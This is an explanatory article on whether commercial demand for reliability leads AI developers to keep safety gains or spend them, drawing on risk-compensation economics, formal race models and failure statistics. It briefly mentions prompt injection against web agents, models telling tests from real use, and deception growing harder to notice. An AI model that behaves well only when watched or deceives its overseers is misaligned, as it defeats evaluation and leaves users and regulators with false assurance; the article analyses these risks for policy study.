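# Commercial demand for reliability, and whether AI developers keep or spend their safety gains

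## The question and the two answers to it

A safety gain is a fall in the risk of harm from an AI system, assuming that people build, release and use it in the same way as before. In practice, those things rarely stay the same. A developer with a safer model can keep the lower risk, or it can spend the gain by releasing the next model a few months early, letting it take on longer and more valuable tasks, or dropping some of the human checks around it. The choice depends partly on commercial incentives. On one view, business customers, insurers and regulators all reward reliable systems, so a developer has a commercial reason to keep its gains. On the opposing view, customers pay mainly for what a model can do and cannot see a fall in the odds of a rare disaster, so a developer loses little by spending that part of the gain.

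### Risk compensation, from drivers to companies

Economists call spending a safety gain "risk compensation" or "offsetting", and their standard example is the American car. In the mid to late 1960s the federal government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. Deaths among people inside cars had fallen, but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen, as David Henderson recounts in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman's tentative explanation was that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash drive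 more aggressively. Henderson treats this as an example of the law of demand, in which people drive faster because seat belts reduce the injuries they can expect from doing so.

Most of the argument since then has been about how large the offsetting is. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Peltzman now calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says the remaining dispute is over how large the offsetting is in particular cases.

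Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied individual drivers instead of national totals. They followed 1,307 people in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the probability of an injury by 20 percent and of a death by up to 40 percent. Winston and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But the original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to show whether drivers offset all of the safety gain or only part of it, especially for airbags, which work by reducing the harm from serious crashes.

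Research on cyclists is similarly mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 study of Israeli police records, cites research in which men rode faster with a helmet on and research in which helmets made no difference to speed. It also cites a meta-analysis that found fewer injuries among helmet wearers and limited evidence of any harm. Theory does not settle the question either, because in the model that Winston and colleagues use, a driver who gets an airbag may keep all, some or none of the extra safety, or may even end up less safe than before.

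Drivers who speed risk their own lives, but a developer that releases a riskier model bears only part of the harm. The rest falls on users and strangers, as it fell on pedestrians in Peltzman's data. Developers also compete with one another. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model, built by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies trade safety against performance. In one scenario, every company adopts the same safety breakthrough, but the deployed systems end up as risky as before because each company has traded the added safety for performance to get ahead of the others. Philip Trammell, whose *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) works out the mathematics for a single developer, suggests that something similar may already have happened. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a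 model's answers, makes models more reliable, and may therefore have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. However, customers can also pay a developer to stay careful.

### How much of a gain a developer has spent

The offset share is the part of the expected fall in risk that changed behaviour takes back:

offset share = (risk after − risk with behaviour unchanged) ÷ (risk before − risk with behaviour unchanged)

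At 0% the developer has kept the whole gain, at 100% it has kept none, and above 100% the risk has gone up.

A hypothetical AI agent reads web pages and acts on them for its user. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a page or document cause it to act against the user. At first, 10% of these attacks succeed. If the agent has 1,000 users and each faces one attack, the developer should expect 100 successful attacks. Better training then cuts the success rate to 1%, which would reduce the expected number to 10 if the number of users stayed the same. But a safer agent is easier to sell, so the developer opens it to more people and the number of users grows to 5,000. The expected number of successful attacks is now 50. It has fallen by 50 instead of 90, so the developer has spent 40/90, or 44%, of the safety gain on wider use. At 10,000 users, the expected number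 would return to 100 and the developer would have spent the whole gain.

Each user, though, is ten times safer than before. Measured per use, the offset share is zero, so a customer concerned only with their own safety has no reason to complain. A regulator who counts victims sees a much smaller improvement. Suppose the developer also removes a step in which the user confirms each action, and the success rate rises to 4%. Every user then loses a third of the gain, and the expected total is 200 successful attacks, twice the starting figure, for an offset share of 211%. Greater capability can also push the offset share above 100%, even if the number of successful attacks stays the same. If the new agent can move money and the average successful attack does three times the damage, then 50 successes at the 1% rate do as much damage as 150 of the old kind, and the offset share is 156%.

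The calculation assumes that the extra users came because the agent got safer. If they would have come anyway, the right comparison is 500 successes without the improvement against 50 with it, and the developer has spent none of the gain. The offset share is therefore hard to estimate for a real company, since AI use has been growing for many reasons. A spent gain is not wasted, since four thousand more people have an agent that they presumably find useful. Henderson made the same point to Peltzman when Peltzman first presented the car study, saying that a quicker journey is a benefit even if the death rate doesn't change.

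### Reliability and tail risk

People on both sides of the debate use the word "safety" for both reliability and tail risk. Reliability is how consistently a system does its task without errors that its user can notice. Tail risk is the risk of very rare, very costly failures. If a firm gives a model 10,000 tasks a year, an error that occurs once in a hundred tasks will happen about a hundred times a year, and the firm will complain. A failure that occurs once in ten million tasks will happen to that firm, on average, once in a thousand years. If the everyday error costs $10 and the rare failure $1 billion, the expected annual loss is $1,000 from everyday errors and $1 million from the rare failure, but the firm's own records will almost certainly contain only the everyday errors.

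Reliability and tail risk do overlap. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, gives the examples of a classifier that mislabels fewer objects and a language model that misleads fewer people because it gets more facts right. It warns that such cases make it easy to mistake better performance for better safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) makes a related point about the safety tests that developers cite. If scores on a test closely track general capability, they tend to rise as models get more capable, but overall risk need not fall, because other dangers can appear or worsen with scale. A developer could therefore publish better safety scores every year with no fall in tail risk.

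Higher reliability can even increase tail risk, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Some researchers have also taken comfort from ordinary errors, since a model that makes mistakes on routine work would presumably make them when it tried to deceive people about what it was doing, and someone would notice. If they are right, deception will become harder to notice as developers meet customers' demand for fewer errors.

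### Who could pay, and for what

Business buyers can test a model on their own work, count its errors and switch to a competitor, so reliability is what they are best placed to reward. They have a reason to pay for a lower risk of rare, severe losses only where they expect to bear those losses themselves and can tell which model carries less risk. Individual consumers test less and have less money to spend on finding out which model is more reliable.

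Insurers are, in principle, a more promising source of pressure to reduce tail risk. An insurer covers losses for many clients, so it sees rare events that no single client would. If it can estimate how much safer one system is than another, it has a direct financial reason to charge less to insure the safer one. Courts can make a developer pay after harm occurs, while regulators and government buyers can demand, in advance, evidence that an ordinary customer would never ask for.

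Whether developers keep or spend their safety gains depends largely on the form of the demand. A fixed standard sets a maximum level of risk and offers no reward for doing better. It gives a developer whose model fails a strong reason to improve, but once a safety gain brings the model well within the standard, the developer can spend the surplus and still pass.

### The case for market discipline

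The clearest advocates work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, quotes the company's co-founder and policy chief, Jack Clark, on its "essential bet": "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gives the reason: "Businesses value trust and reliability." On this view, research into making models follow human intentions, and into why they give the answers they do, also addresses corporate customers' worries, such as leaked secrets and invented facts. Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to the public, where companies tend to end up selling attention to advertisers and making their products addictive. He hopes that Anthropic's conduct will press competitors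 to match it, which the company calls a "race to the top".

Kahn's article offers some support for this view. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and rarely make things up. Both executives have something to sell, and Jensen is describing reliability, which tells us little about tail risk. Kahn also writes that Claude has won business customers largely because it outperforms its rivals at tasks they care about, especially coding. Sales made for that reason fit the opposing view just as well.

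Joe Carlsmith, who is worried about the outcome, makes a more general argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He notes that a system is of little commercial use without some degree of alignment, which means getting it to pursue what its developers and users intend. Accidents are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A developer that understood this would become more careful as the stakes rose.

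Other proponents expect society as a whole, and not only customers, to demand safety. People tolerate a chatbot that misbehaves, but they would not tolerate a system more capable than any human that had a one-in-ten chance of destroying them. As AI grows more powerful, the press, employees, company boards and governments would react with great force, though perhaps late and clumsily, as they did to covid in early 2020. Disagreement among experts about whether a system was safe could be enough to keep it off the market. Alignment would then be the bottleneck for deployment, and a developer with a convincing solution would have an advantage over its rivals. Even if there were only a 50% chance of this happening, such a solution would be worth a great deal of money.

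In its strongest form, this view holds that competition to sell useful and dependable products will produce aligned AI as a by-product, with no new law. A milder version adds the consciences of employees, existing regulation and social norms. Amodei does not hold the strong view. In the TIME profile, he likened the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off, and said the aim was to change the incentives. If customers already paid for every kind of safety, there would be no such dilemma. In an interview that Fortune quoted, Amodei said he had always advocated "responsible and thoughtful regulation", and in September 2026 he said "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) reports that Karnofsky, who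 has also joined Anthropic, hopes to influence other companies by developing cheap safety measures that they might adopt and by trying out policies that regulators could impose, neither of which depends on customer demand.

### The case against relying on it

Sceptics also expect developers to spend heavily to avoid another episode like that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic replies reached the front page of the New York Times in 2023. But they argue that commerce rewards a system for appearing to do what its users want, whether or not it actually does so or will continue to as it becomes more powerful. Training against complaints removes the behaviour that people complain about, but if a model can tell when someone is watching, or if its work is too complicated for anyone to check, good reviews are weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour. Carlsmith reaches the same worry through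 the commercial argument. He reasons that because visibly unreliable systems will not sell, the dangerous ones to think about are those that behave well enough to be attractive.

Early improvements in safety also increase sales more than later ones do. A bank can use a model for more tasks if its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but cutting the odds of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in ten million makes no difference to the bank's daily work. The commercial reward for safety may therefore fade while the need for it is still growing with the power of the systems. Research money would then go to the faults that block a sale, and success in fixing those could persuade developers and the public that the harder problems had been solved too.

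Offsetting makes this worse. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares safety measures to chalk for an inexperienced rock climber. Without chalk the climber slips a few feet from the ground, but with it the climber gets high enough for the fall to be fatal. Likewise, a safety measure does harm if it only postpones the first failure until the system is more powerful, and if a more powerful system does more damage when it fails. The argument depends on the measure only postponing failure, which nobody has shown to be true of AI safety measures. Chalk that got the climber safely to the top would be a good thing. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, raised a more practical concern, telling Perrigo that developers' voluntary safety commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

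Proponents have two replies. One is that the restraint comes from society's power to block deployment, so it matters little what customers can see. Officials and experts would then need, in time, tests that a well-behaved but dangerous model could not pass. The other reply, from a reader of Trammell's notes, is that a developer can spend a safety gain only if fear of accidents was holding it back. Companies already going as fast as they can have no caution left to relax, so nothing offsets the benefit of their safety work. Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not constraining developers much in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems became more useful and more dangerous.

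### What each side predicts

Much of the evidence is expected under both views, including falling error rates, firms telling pollsters they care about trust, and advertisements about safety. The views differ in their predictions about tail risk and about what a developer does in the months after a safety gain.

| Where to look | If market discipline works | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
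| Buyers | Some pay more, or accept less capability, for lower tail risk | They pay for capability and for fewer visible errors; lower tail risk alone wins no sales |
| Developers | Release dates, access and supervision change little after a safety gain, and the offset share stays low | Releases come sooner, agents get more freedom and checks disappear; the offset share is high and may pass 100% |
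| Insurers | Premiums fall for safer models, including cover for rare and very large losses | Policies exclude or cap those losses, or cost the same whichever model the client uses |
| Fixed standards | Developers keep a margin beyond the line because someone pays for it | Developers stay near the line and spend the surplus |
| Rising capability | Demand for safety grows with the stakes | Work on visible errors continues, and work on rare failures lags unless the law compels it |

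Developers could also keep the safety gains that customers can measure and spend the rest. Even when a developer keeps a gain, market pressure may not be the reason. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and, despite the commercial incentive to release it, held it back for further safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo estimates that Anthropic's decision probably cost it billions of dollars. Market discipline can explain such caution only if customers paid for it or were at least about to leave without it.

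## Models of a developer who is paid for reliability

Even if customers pay for caution, a developer may still spend its next safety gain. That decision depends on how the reward for caution changes as the system gets safer, and if demand for reliability is steady, the reward may not change at all. The simplest model of this decision is in Philip Trammell's notes on risk compensation, which has a single developer and no customers who care about safety.

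### A developer without safety-minded customers

Trammell writes S for the safety work behind a system and C for its capability, a figure that also covers how widely the developer deploys it. The developer takes S as it finds it and chooses only C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which is 100% when C is zero and falls as C rises, more slowly the larger S is. A catastrophe leaves the developer with nothing. Without one it gets C + k, where k is what it would have if it released nothing dangerous. For a company, k could be the profit from an older, harmless product. The developer picks C to maximise

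e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and lowers the chance of ever collecting it at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps going until the two rates are equal, which happens at

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer leaves C at zero. Otherwise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

When k is zero, that chance is e^(−1), or 37%, for every value of S. If safety work doubles, the developer chooses twice as much capability, so the offset share is 100%. The 37% comes from the exponential curve. If the chance were 1 − C²/S, the developer would settle at 67%, again for every value of S. Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy on carrots, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. A shopper who always splits her budget evenly between the two will buy more carrots when they get cheaper,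 but the same number of potatoes.

When k is above zero, the offset share is more than 100%. With k = 1, the developer releases nothing dangerous until S passes 1, and after that every increase in S makes a catastrophe more likely. In the last column of the table, C is capped at 3, beyond which extra capability is impossible or worthless.

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if C cannot go above 3 |
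|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

Between S = 2 and S = 4 the offset share is 178%, so the safety gain is more than fully offset. Something similar happened in aviation. As Trammell points out, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

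Aviation also shows what happens at the ceiling. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, more safety work made each flight much safer, because recklessness would have gained airlines little more than a few minutes and a slightly cheaper ticket. Researchers have found much stronger offsetting of safety gains in NASCAR racing, where going a little faster can decide who wins. Where an AI developer falls between these two cases depends on how much more it could earn if safety were no concern. The ceiling can also rise, since better chips and training methods increase what a developer could build.

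All of this assumes that the developer knows the odds. If it always overestimates S by a factor of two, then with k = 0 it picks C = 2S, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 37% to 14%.

Trammell also assumes that, as long as no catastrophe happens, the developer's payoff does not depend on safety. Under this assumption, a developer with an unreliable model earns as much as one with a reliable model of the same capability. This would no longer hold if customers paid more for reliability.

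### Adding customers who punish visible failures

The extension that follows is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Trammell. Keep k at zero, and let the failures that customers notice cut the developer's revenue from C to

C × e^(−λC/S)

Here λ (lambda) measures how harshly customers react. At λ = 0 they ignore failures. At λ = 1, a developer that set C equal to S would lose 63% of its potential revenue, and at λ = 4 it would lose 98%. The developer now maximises C × e^(−(1+λ)C/S), which gives

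C = S/(1 + λ)

and a chance of avoiding catastrophe of e^(−1/(1+λ)).

| Customers' reaction, λ | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | After S doubles, if C stayed put | After S doubles and the developer responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 37% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | S/2 | 61% | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | S/5 | 82% | 90% | 82% |

Demanding customers reduce the risk of catastrophe here from 63% to 18%, although they react only to ordinary failures. (The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.) S does not appear in the formula for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the offset share is 100% in every row. Customers can therefore make a developer much more careful without getting it to keep any of its next safety gain. Anthropic's executives could be right that business customers reward trust, and a sceptic could still be right about what happens after a breakthrough.

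The illustration makes visible failures and catastrophes depend on the same S, as if one kind of safety work prevented both. They may come apart. Write T for the safety work that prevents visible failures and keep S for the work that prevents catastrophes. The developer then chooses

C = 1 ÷ (λ/T + 1/S)

With λ = 4 and both kinds of safety at 10, C is 2 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 82%, as before. If T alone doubles to 20, customers see fewer failures and the developer raises C to 3.3, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 72%. If S alone doubles, C rises only to 2.2 and the chance rises to 89%. It would have risen to 90% if the developer had not reacted, so the offset share is 12%.

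Customers' complaints were holding this developer back much more than its own fear of catastrophe. A fall in complaints therefore gives it plenty of room to push further, while a fall in the hidden risk gives it little, because the complaints are still there. This is close to the reverse of the guess that developers keep the safety gains customers can measure and spend the rest. The model covers only what happens once somebody has done the safety work, and doesn't explain why a developer would pay for work that its customers cannot see.

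### Fixed standards

Suppose an insurer or regulator allows a system on the market only if C/S is no higher than some limit r. If the developer would have stayed below r anyway, the limit changes nothing. Otherwise, the developer sets C = rS, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−r). With r = 0.1 this is 90%, better than any row of the table above. If S then doubles, the developer doubles C, and the chance is still 90%. An error budget, which lets a software team release new features until it has used up a set allowance of failures, works the same way.

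A binding standard prevents the worst outcome in Trammell's model. With k = 1 and no standard, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% at S = 2 towards 37% as safety improves. With a standard of r = 0.5, it stays at 61% from S = 2 onwards, because the developer wants to exceed the limit but cannot. The standard therefore reduces the offset share from more than 100% to 100%.

If the rule limits C itself (capability or the scale of deployment) instead of the level of risk, the developer cannot use its safety gain to increase C, so it keeps the whole gain. Trammell mentions combining more safety work with a cap on capability as one way to avoid risk compensation. The drawback is that the cap also blocks uses that the safety work has made safe.

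### When demand does make a developer keep its gains

In the λ model, a developer keeps its safety gains if customers have all the capability they want. If λ = 4 and revenue stops growing once C reaches 3, the developer reaches that point when S is 15, and every later improvement in S lowers the risk. Demand has to stop growing or nearly stop, because diminishing returns are not enough. If revenue grew only with the square root of C, a developer whose customers ignored failures would choose C = S/2 and stay at 61% however much S improved.

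The other possibility is that customers become stricter as the product improves. If λ rises from 1 to 3 while S doubles from 10 to 20, the developer leaves C at 5 and the chance goes from 61% to 78%, so it keeps the whole gain. This would happen without anyone planning it if buyers' tolerance shrank as the systems became more powerful, perhaps because a failure in a more powerful system costs them more. Setting λ equal to C gives these results:

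| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% |
| 21 | 3 | 87% |
| 36 | 4 | 89% |

Capability still grows, but more slowly than safety, and between S = 10 and S = 21 the developer spends about 47% of the safety gain and keeps the rest. This version is closest to what advocates of market discipline mean when they say demand for safety will grow with the stakes. It requires customers not only to value reliability but to value it more with each generation of models, and their growing strictness has to reduce the developer's revenue.

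### Buyers who spend the gain themselves

Even if a developer changes nothing, its customers can use up the gain by giving the model harder work. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. It completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% per step, it completes 90% of them. If customers then give it tasks with 1,000 steps, its completion rate falls back to 37%.

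The 37% recurs because a more reliable model can lead a buyer to choose longer tasks. The chance of finishing a task is very nearly e^(−C/S), the formula in Trammell's model, where C is the number of steps in the task and S is the average number of steps between errors. Suppose a buyer's staff can set up only so many tasks a day, and the buyer values a finished task by its length and gets nothing from a failed one. That buyer does best by choosing tasks of about 100 steps when the model is 99% reliable at each step, and about 1,000 steps when it is 99.9% reliable. The buyer would see the same failure rate year after year, and sincerely keep complaining about reliability, while the model became ten times more reliable at each step.

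In real tasks, agents can often recover from mistakes. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) calculates how much retries help when an agent can notice its own mistakes. With one independent second attempt at each step, an agent that is right 99% of the time fails at only one step in 10,000, so it completes 99% of 100-step tasks and 90% of 1,000-step tasks. Coding allows such retries because a programmer's tests catch many errors. But a retry can't undo a payment to the wrong account or fix an error that nobody notices, so these failures still accumulate as tasks get longer.

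### Selling safety to businesses that bear the cost of accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a possible source of the pressure that λ represents in the illustration. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The language model cuts the firms' costs but sometimes causes an accident, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version, the firms bear all the losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputation, and the developer bears none.

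The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. Each firm then decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. The developer never pays for an accident, but it still has a reason to prevent them. A firm gains more from the model if it expects fewer accidents or needs less safety training, and bargaining gives the developer a share of that gain through the fee.

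The developer collects only a share of the benefit, however. Suppose that extra safety work would save each of ten firms $100,000 a year and that bargaining splits the saving evenly. Leaving aside the effects on competition between the firms, the developer collects $500,000 of a total benefit of $1 million. If the work costs $700,000, the developer will not do it, although the firms would be better off if they paid for it jointly. The developer has to spend the money before the bargaining starts, and by then no firm has a reason to repay it. Competition between the firms pushes the developer to invest more, because they compete on safety and spend more on it than would be best for their combined profits, which also raises the fees they will pay. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the developer may underinvest.

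In the model, as long as the firms do any safety work of their own, each tops up the developer's contribution to a fixed total. If that total is 100 units and the developer supplies 20, each firm supplies 80. If the developer raises its contribution to 60, each firm cuts its own to 40, and accidents are as frequent as before. The developer has kept its gain in the sense that its AI model is safer, but the firms have offset it by doing less themselves. They cut back because they had already bought as much safety as was worth its price to them, and the developer's extra contribution saves them money.

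While the firms are still adding to the developer's safety work, extra work by the developer saves them training costs but prevents no accidents. The developer therefore earns its higher fee only for those savings, and its spending does not depend on how costly accidents are. If fines for accidents doubled, the firms would do more safety work and the developer would do no more than before. A higher cost of accidents makes the developer spend more only when it does all the safety work and the firms have stopped investing. The developer is more likely to do all the work when it has many customers, because the same safety training serves all of them.

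Firms respond to minimum standards in the same way. If an audit rule makes the developer do 60 units instead of 20, the firms do 40 fewer and the total stays at 100. A rule for the finished product raises the total if it requires more than 100. But as long as that rule binds and the firms are doing part of the work, they still cut back one for one when the developer does more. Very strict rules could also make the firms stop using the model, or drive the developer out of the market.

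Tsoy restricts the analysis to everyday errors that more safety data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophes. The developer in the paper does not choose how capable its model is or when to release it, so it cannot trade a safety gain for greater capability or an earlier release. The paper explains well how demand for reliability reaches a developer, but it cannot show what the developer does with the resulting safety gain.

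### Developers in a race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the release decision of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe if it succeeds. When more firms join the race, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

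Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the loss from a catastrophe falls on all the racers and so doesn't affect when each one decides to move.

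A penalty from customers would not drop out in this way, because a firm whose product fails loses its own customers, and its rivals may gain them. So a reward for reliability could make racing firms more careful even where the fear of a common disaster does not. How much more careful depends on the size of the reward compared with the prize for coming first.

A contest much simpler than the Chicago one, again this reference's own illustration, gives a rough idea. Each of N firms chooses a level of risk z, and a firm that puts more into speed has a higher z. Its chance of coming first is its share of everyone's z, and it collects the prize V only if its system turns out to be safe, which has probability 1 − z. Customers add a reliability income of (R/N) × (1 − z) for each firm. When no firm can do better by changing its own choice,

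z = (N − 1) ÷ (2N − 1 + N × R/V)

| Number of firms | Risk with no reliability income | Risk if total reliability income is a tenth of the prize | Risk if it equals the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 38% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 42% | 29% |

Reliability income lowers the risk, but only slightly if the prize is ten times larger. Adding firms still raises the risk in every column, as in the Chicago model. A safety breakthrough lets every firm put more into speed at the same z. It does not change N, R or V, so every firm returns to its old z and the industry uses the whole gain to go faster. An industry would keep the gain only if it were already at full speed.

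The offset can also exceed 100% in a race over time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that advance a technology in steps while observing each other's progress. Each step risks a disaster that ends the industry. In the central case, the firms stop at about the point where the percentage gain in profit from another step no longer exceeds its chance of disaster. Suppose that each step adds 10% to profit and that the chance of disaster rises by one percentage point with each step. The firms stop after ten steps, with a total risk of about 39%. If a safety gain halves the chance of disaster at every step, they take twenty steps and the total risk is 63%. If they had still stopped at ten, it would have been 22%. Customers who disliked unreliable products would reduce the profit from each further step, so the firms would stop earlier.

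Firms can spend safety gains without creating danger in the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). It assumes that there is no danger while capabilities stay at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Two firms can then settle into matching every advance in safety with an equal advance in capability, which keeps the risk at zero. Faster safety research makes this pattern easier to sustain, but an all-out race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can go. The firms in the model have no customers who care about the threshold. If buyers could tell where the threshold was and refused every product above it, each firm would have its own reason to wait.

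Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when one firm credibly commits to more safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and everyone can end up better off. A contract that makes a developer pay heavily for failures might serve as such a commitment if rivals knew of it. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), however, rivals slow only part of the way when a single firm restrains itself, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone.

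Gan also gives a rough idea of how strongly the prize for coming first could push developers to race. In the model, three racing developers get through the period in which AI takes over AI research in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. At racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the accumulated danger by 8.3 points on the model's scale. Impatience, together with each developer's habit of counting only its own share of the danger, would justify refusing a delay only if it saved less than 0.75 points, so the contest for first place has to account for the rest of the gap. If every developer had to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. The speed and the level of danger come from an illustrative scenario by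 the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the relative strength of the developers' motives is more informative than the percentages.

Income from customers plays no part in the payoffs of Gan's developers, so the model does not test whether demand for reliability would slow them. Judging by the model, such demand would have to be very large to compete with the prize. A developer's use of computing power is a rough sign of how it weighs the two. Anthropic has argued harder for market discipline than any other developer, yet according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), serving paying customers took at most 38% of its spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Research, model development, internal use and free users took the rest. Some of that research goes into products that paying customers will buy next year, so the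 split understates how much those customers matter.

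## What buyers can observe about rare failures

In the models so far, customers punish failures, which requires them to know how often a system fails. They know this roughly for everyday errors. But customers can reward only what someone can measure, and rare failures are hard to measure because they are rare.

### Counting failures

If a system fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a buyer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the buyer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

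A firm that gives a model 1,000 tasks a month will see a one-in-a-million failure about once every 83 years. To show from its own records that the failure rate is below one in a million, it would need three million tasks without a failure, which would take 250 years. The firm would also learn very little from a three-month pilot before signing a contract. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing the pilot's 3,000 tasks without a failure, and a model a hundred times safer has a 99.7% chance.

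A developer with 1,000 such customers handles a million tasks a month, so by pooling their records it could gather in three months the evidence that would take one customer 250 years. But that evidence belongs to the developer and covers only the failures that customers noticed and reported.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and resemble future use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. They add that when many applications rely on one model, a single fault can affect all of them. A thousand customers with years of clean records could then have failures in the same week. Developers also replace their models every few months, so buyers have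 to restart their count of trials with each new model.

### An invented purchase

A firm is choosing between model A, which causes a disaster once in a million tasks, and model B, which causes one once in ten million. Each disaster does $1 billion of damage. Model A is also more capable and earns the firm an extra $2 per task. Choosing B prevents an average of 0.9 disasters per million tasks. If the firm would bear $1 million of the damage from each disaster, that reduction is worth $0.90 per task, and the firm should buy A. If it would bear the whole $1 billion, the reduction is worth $900 per task, and it should buy B. B becomes the better choice once the firm's own share of the damage exceeds about $2.2 million per disaster.

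The firm that bears only $1 million would buy A even if it knew both failure rates exactly, because nearly all the damage falls on other people. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the people shown in fake intimate images. Liability is also unclear, because responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. Making the firm or the developer pay for more of the damage would change the decision.

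A firm that bears the whole $1 billion may still buy A because it cannot tell which model is safer. If it thought there was even a 1% chance that B was ten times safer, that chance would be worth $9 per task, well above A's $2 advantage. But A's developer can make the same claim just as easily, and if the firm finds both claims equally believable, they cancel out and only the $2 remains. The firm would change its mind if someone it trusted compared the two models.

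Alternatively, the firm may know that B is ten times safer but think the risk is small anyway. If it believes that A causes a disaster once in a billion tasks, then a tenfold reduction is worth only $0.90 per task, even if the firm would bear the full $1 billion. If that belief is correct, the firm is right to buy A, and if it is mistaken, better evidence about the size of the risk would help.

All of these firms buy the more capable model, so sales figures alone cannot show whether they are unaware of tail risk, protected from it, or reasonably unconcerned about it.

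### Hidden quality

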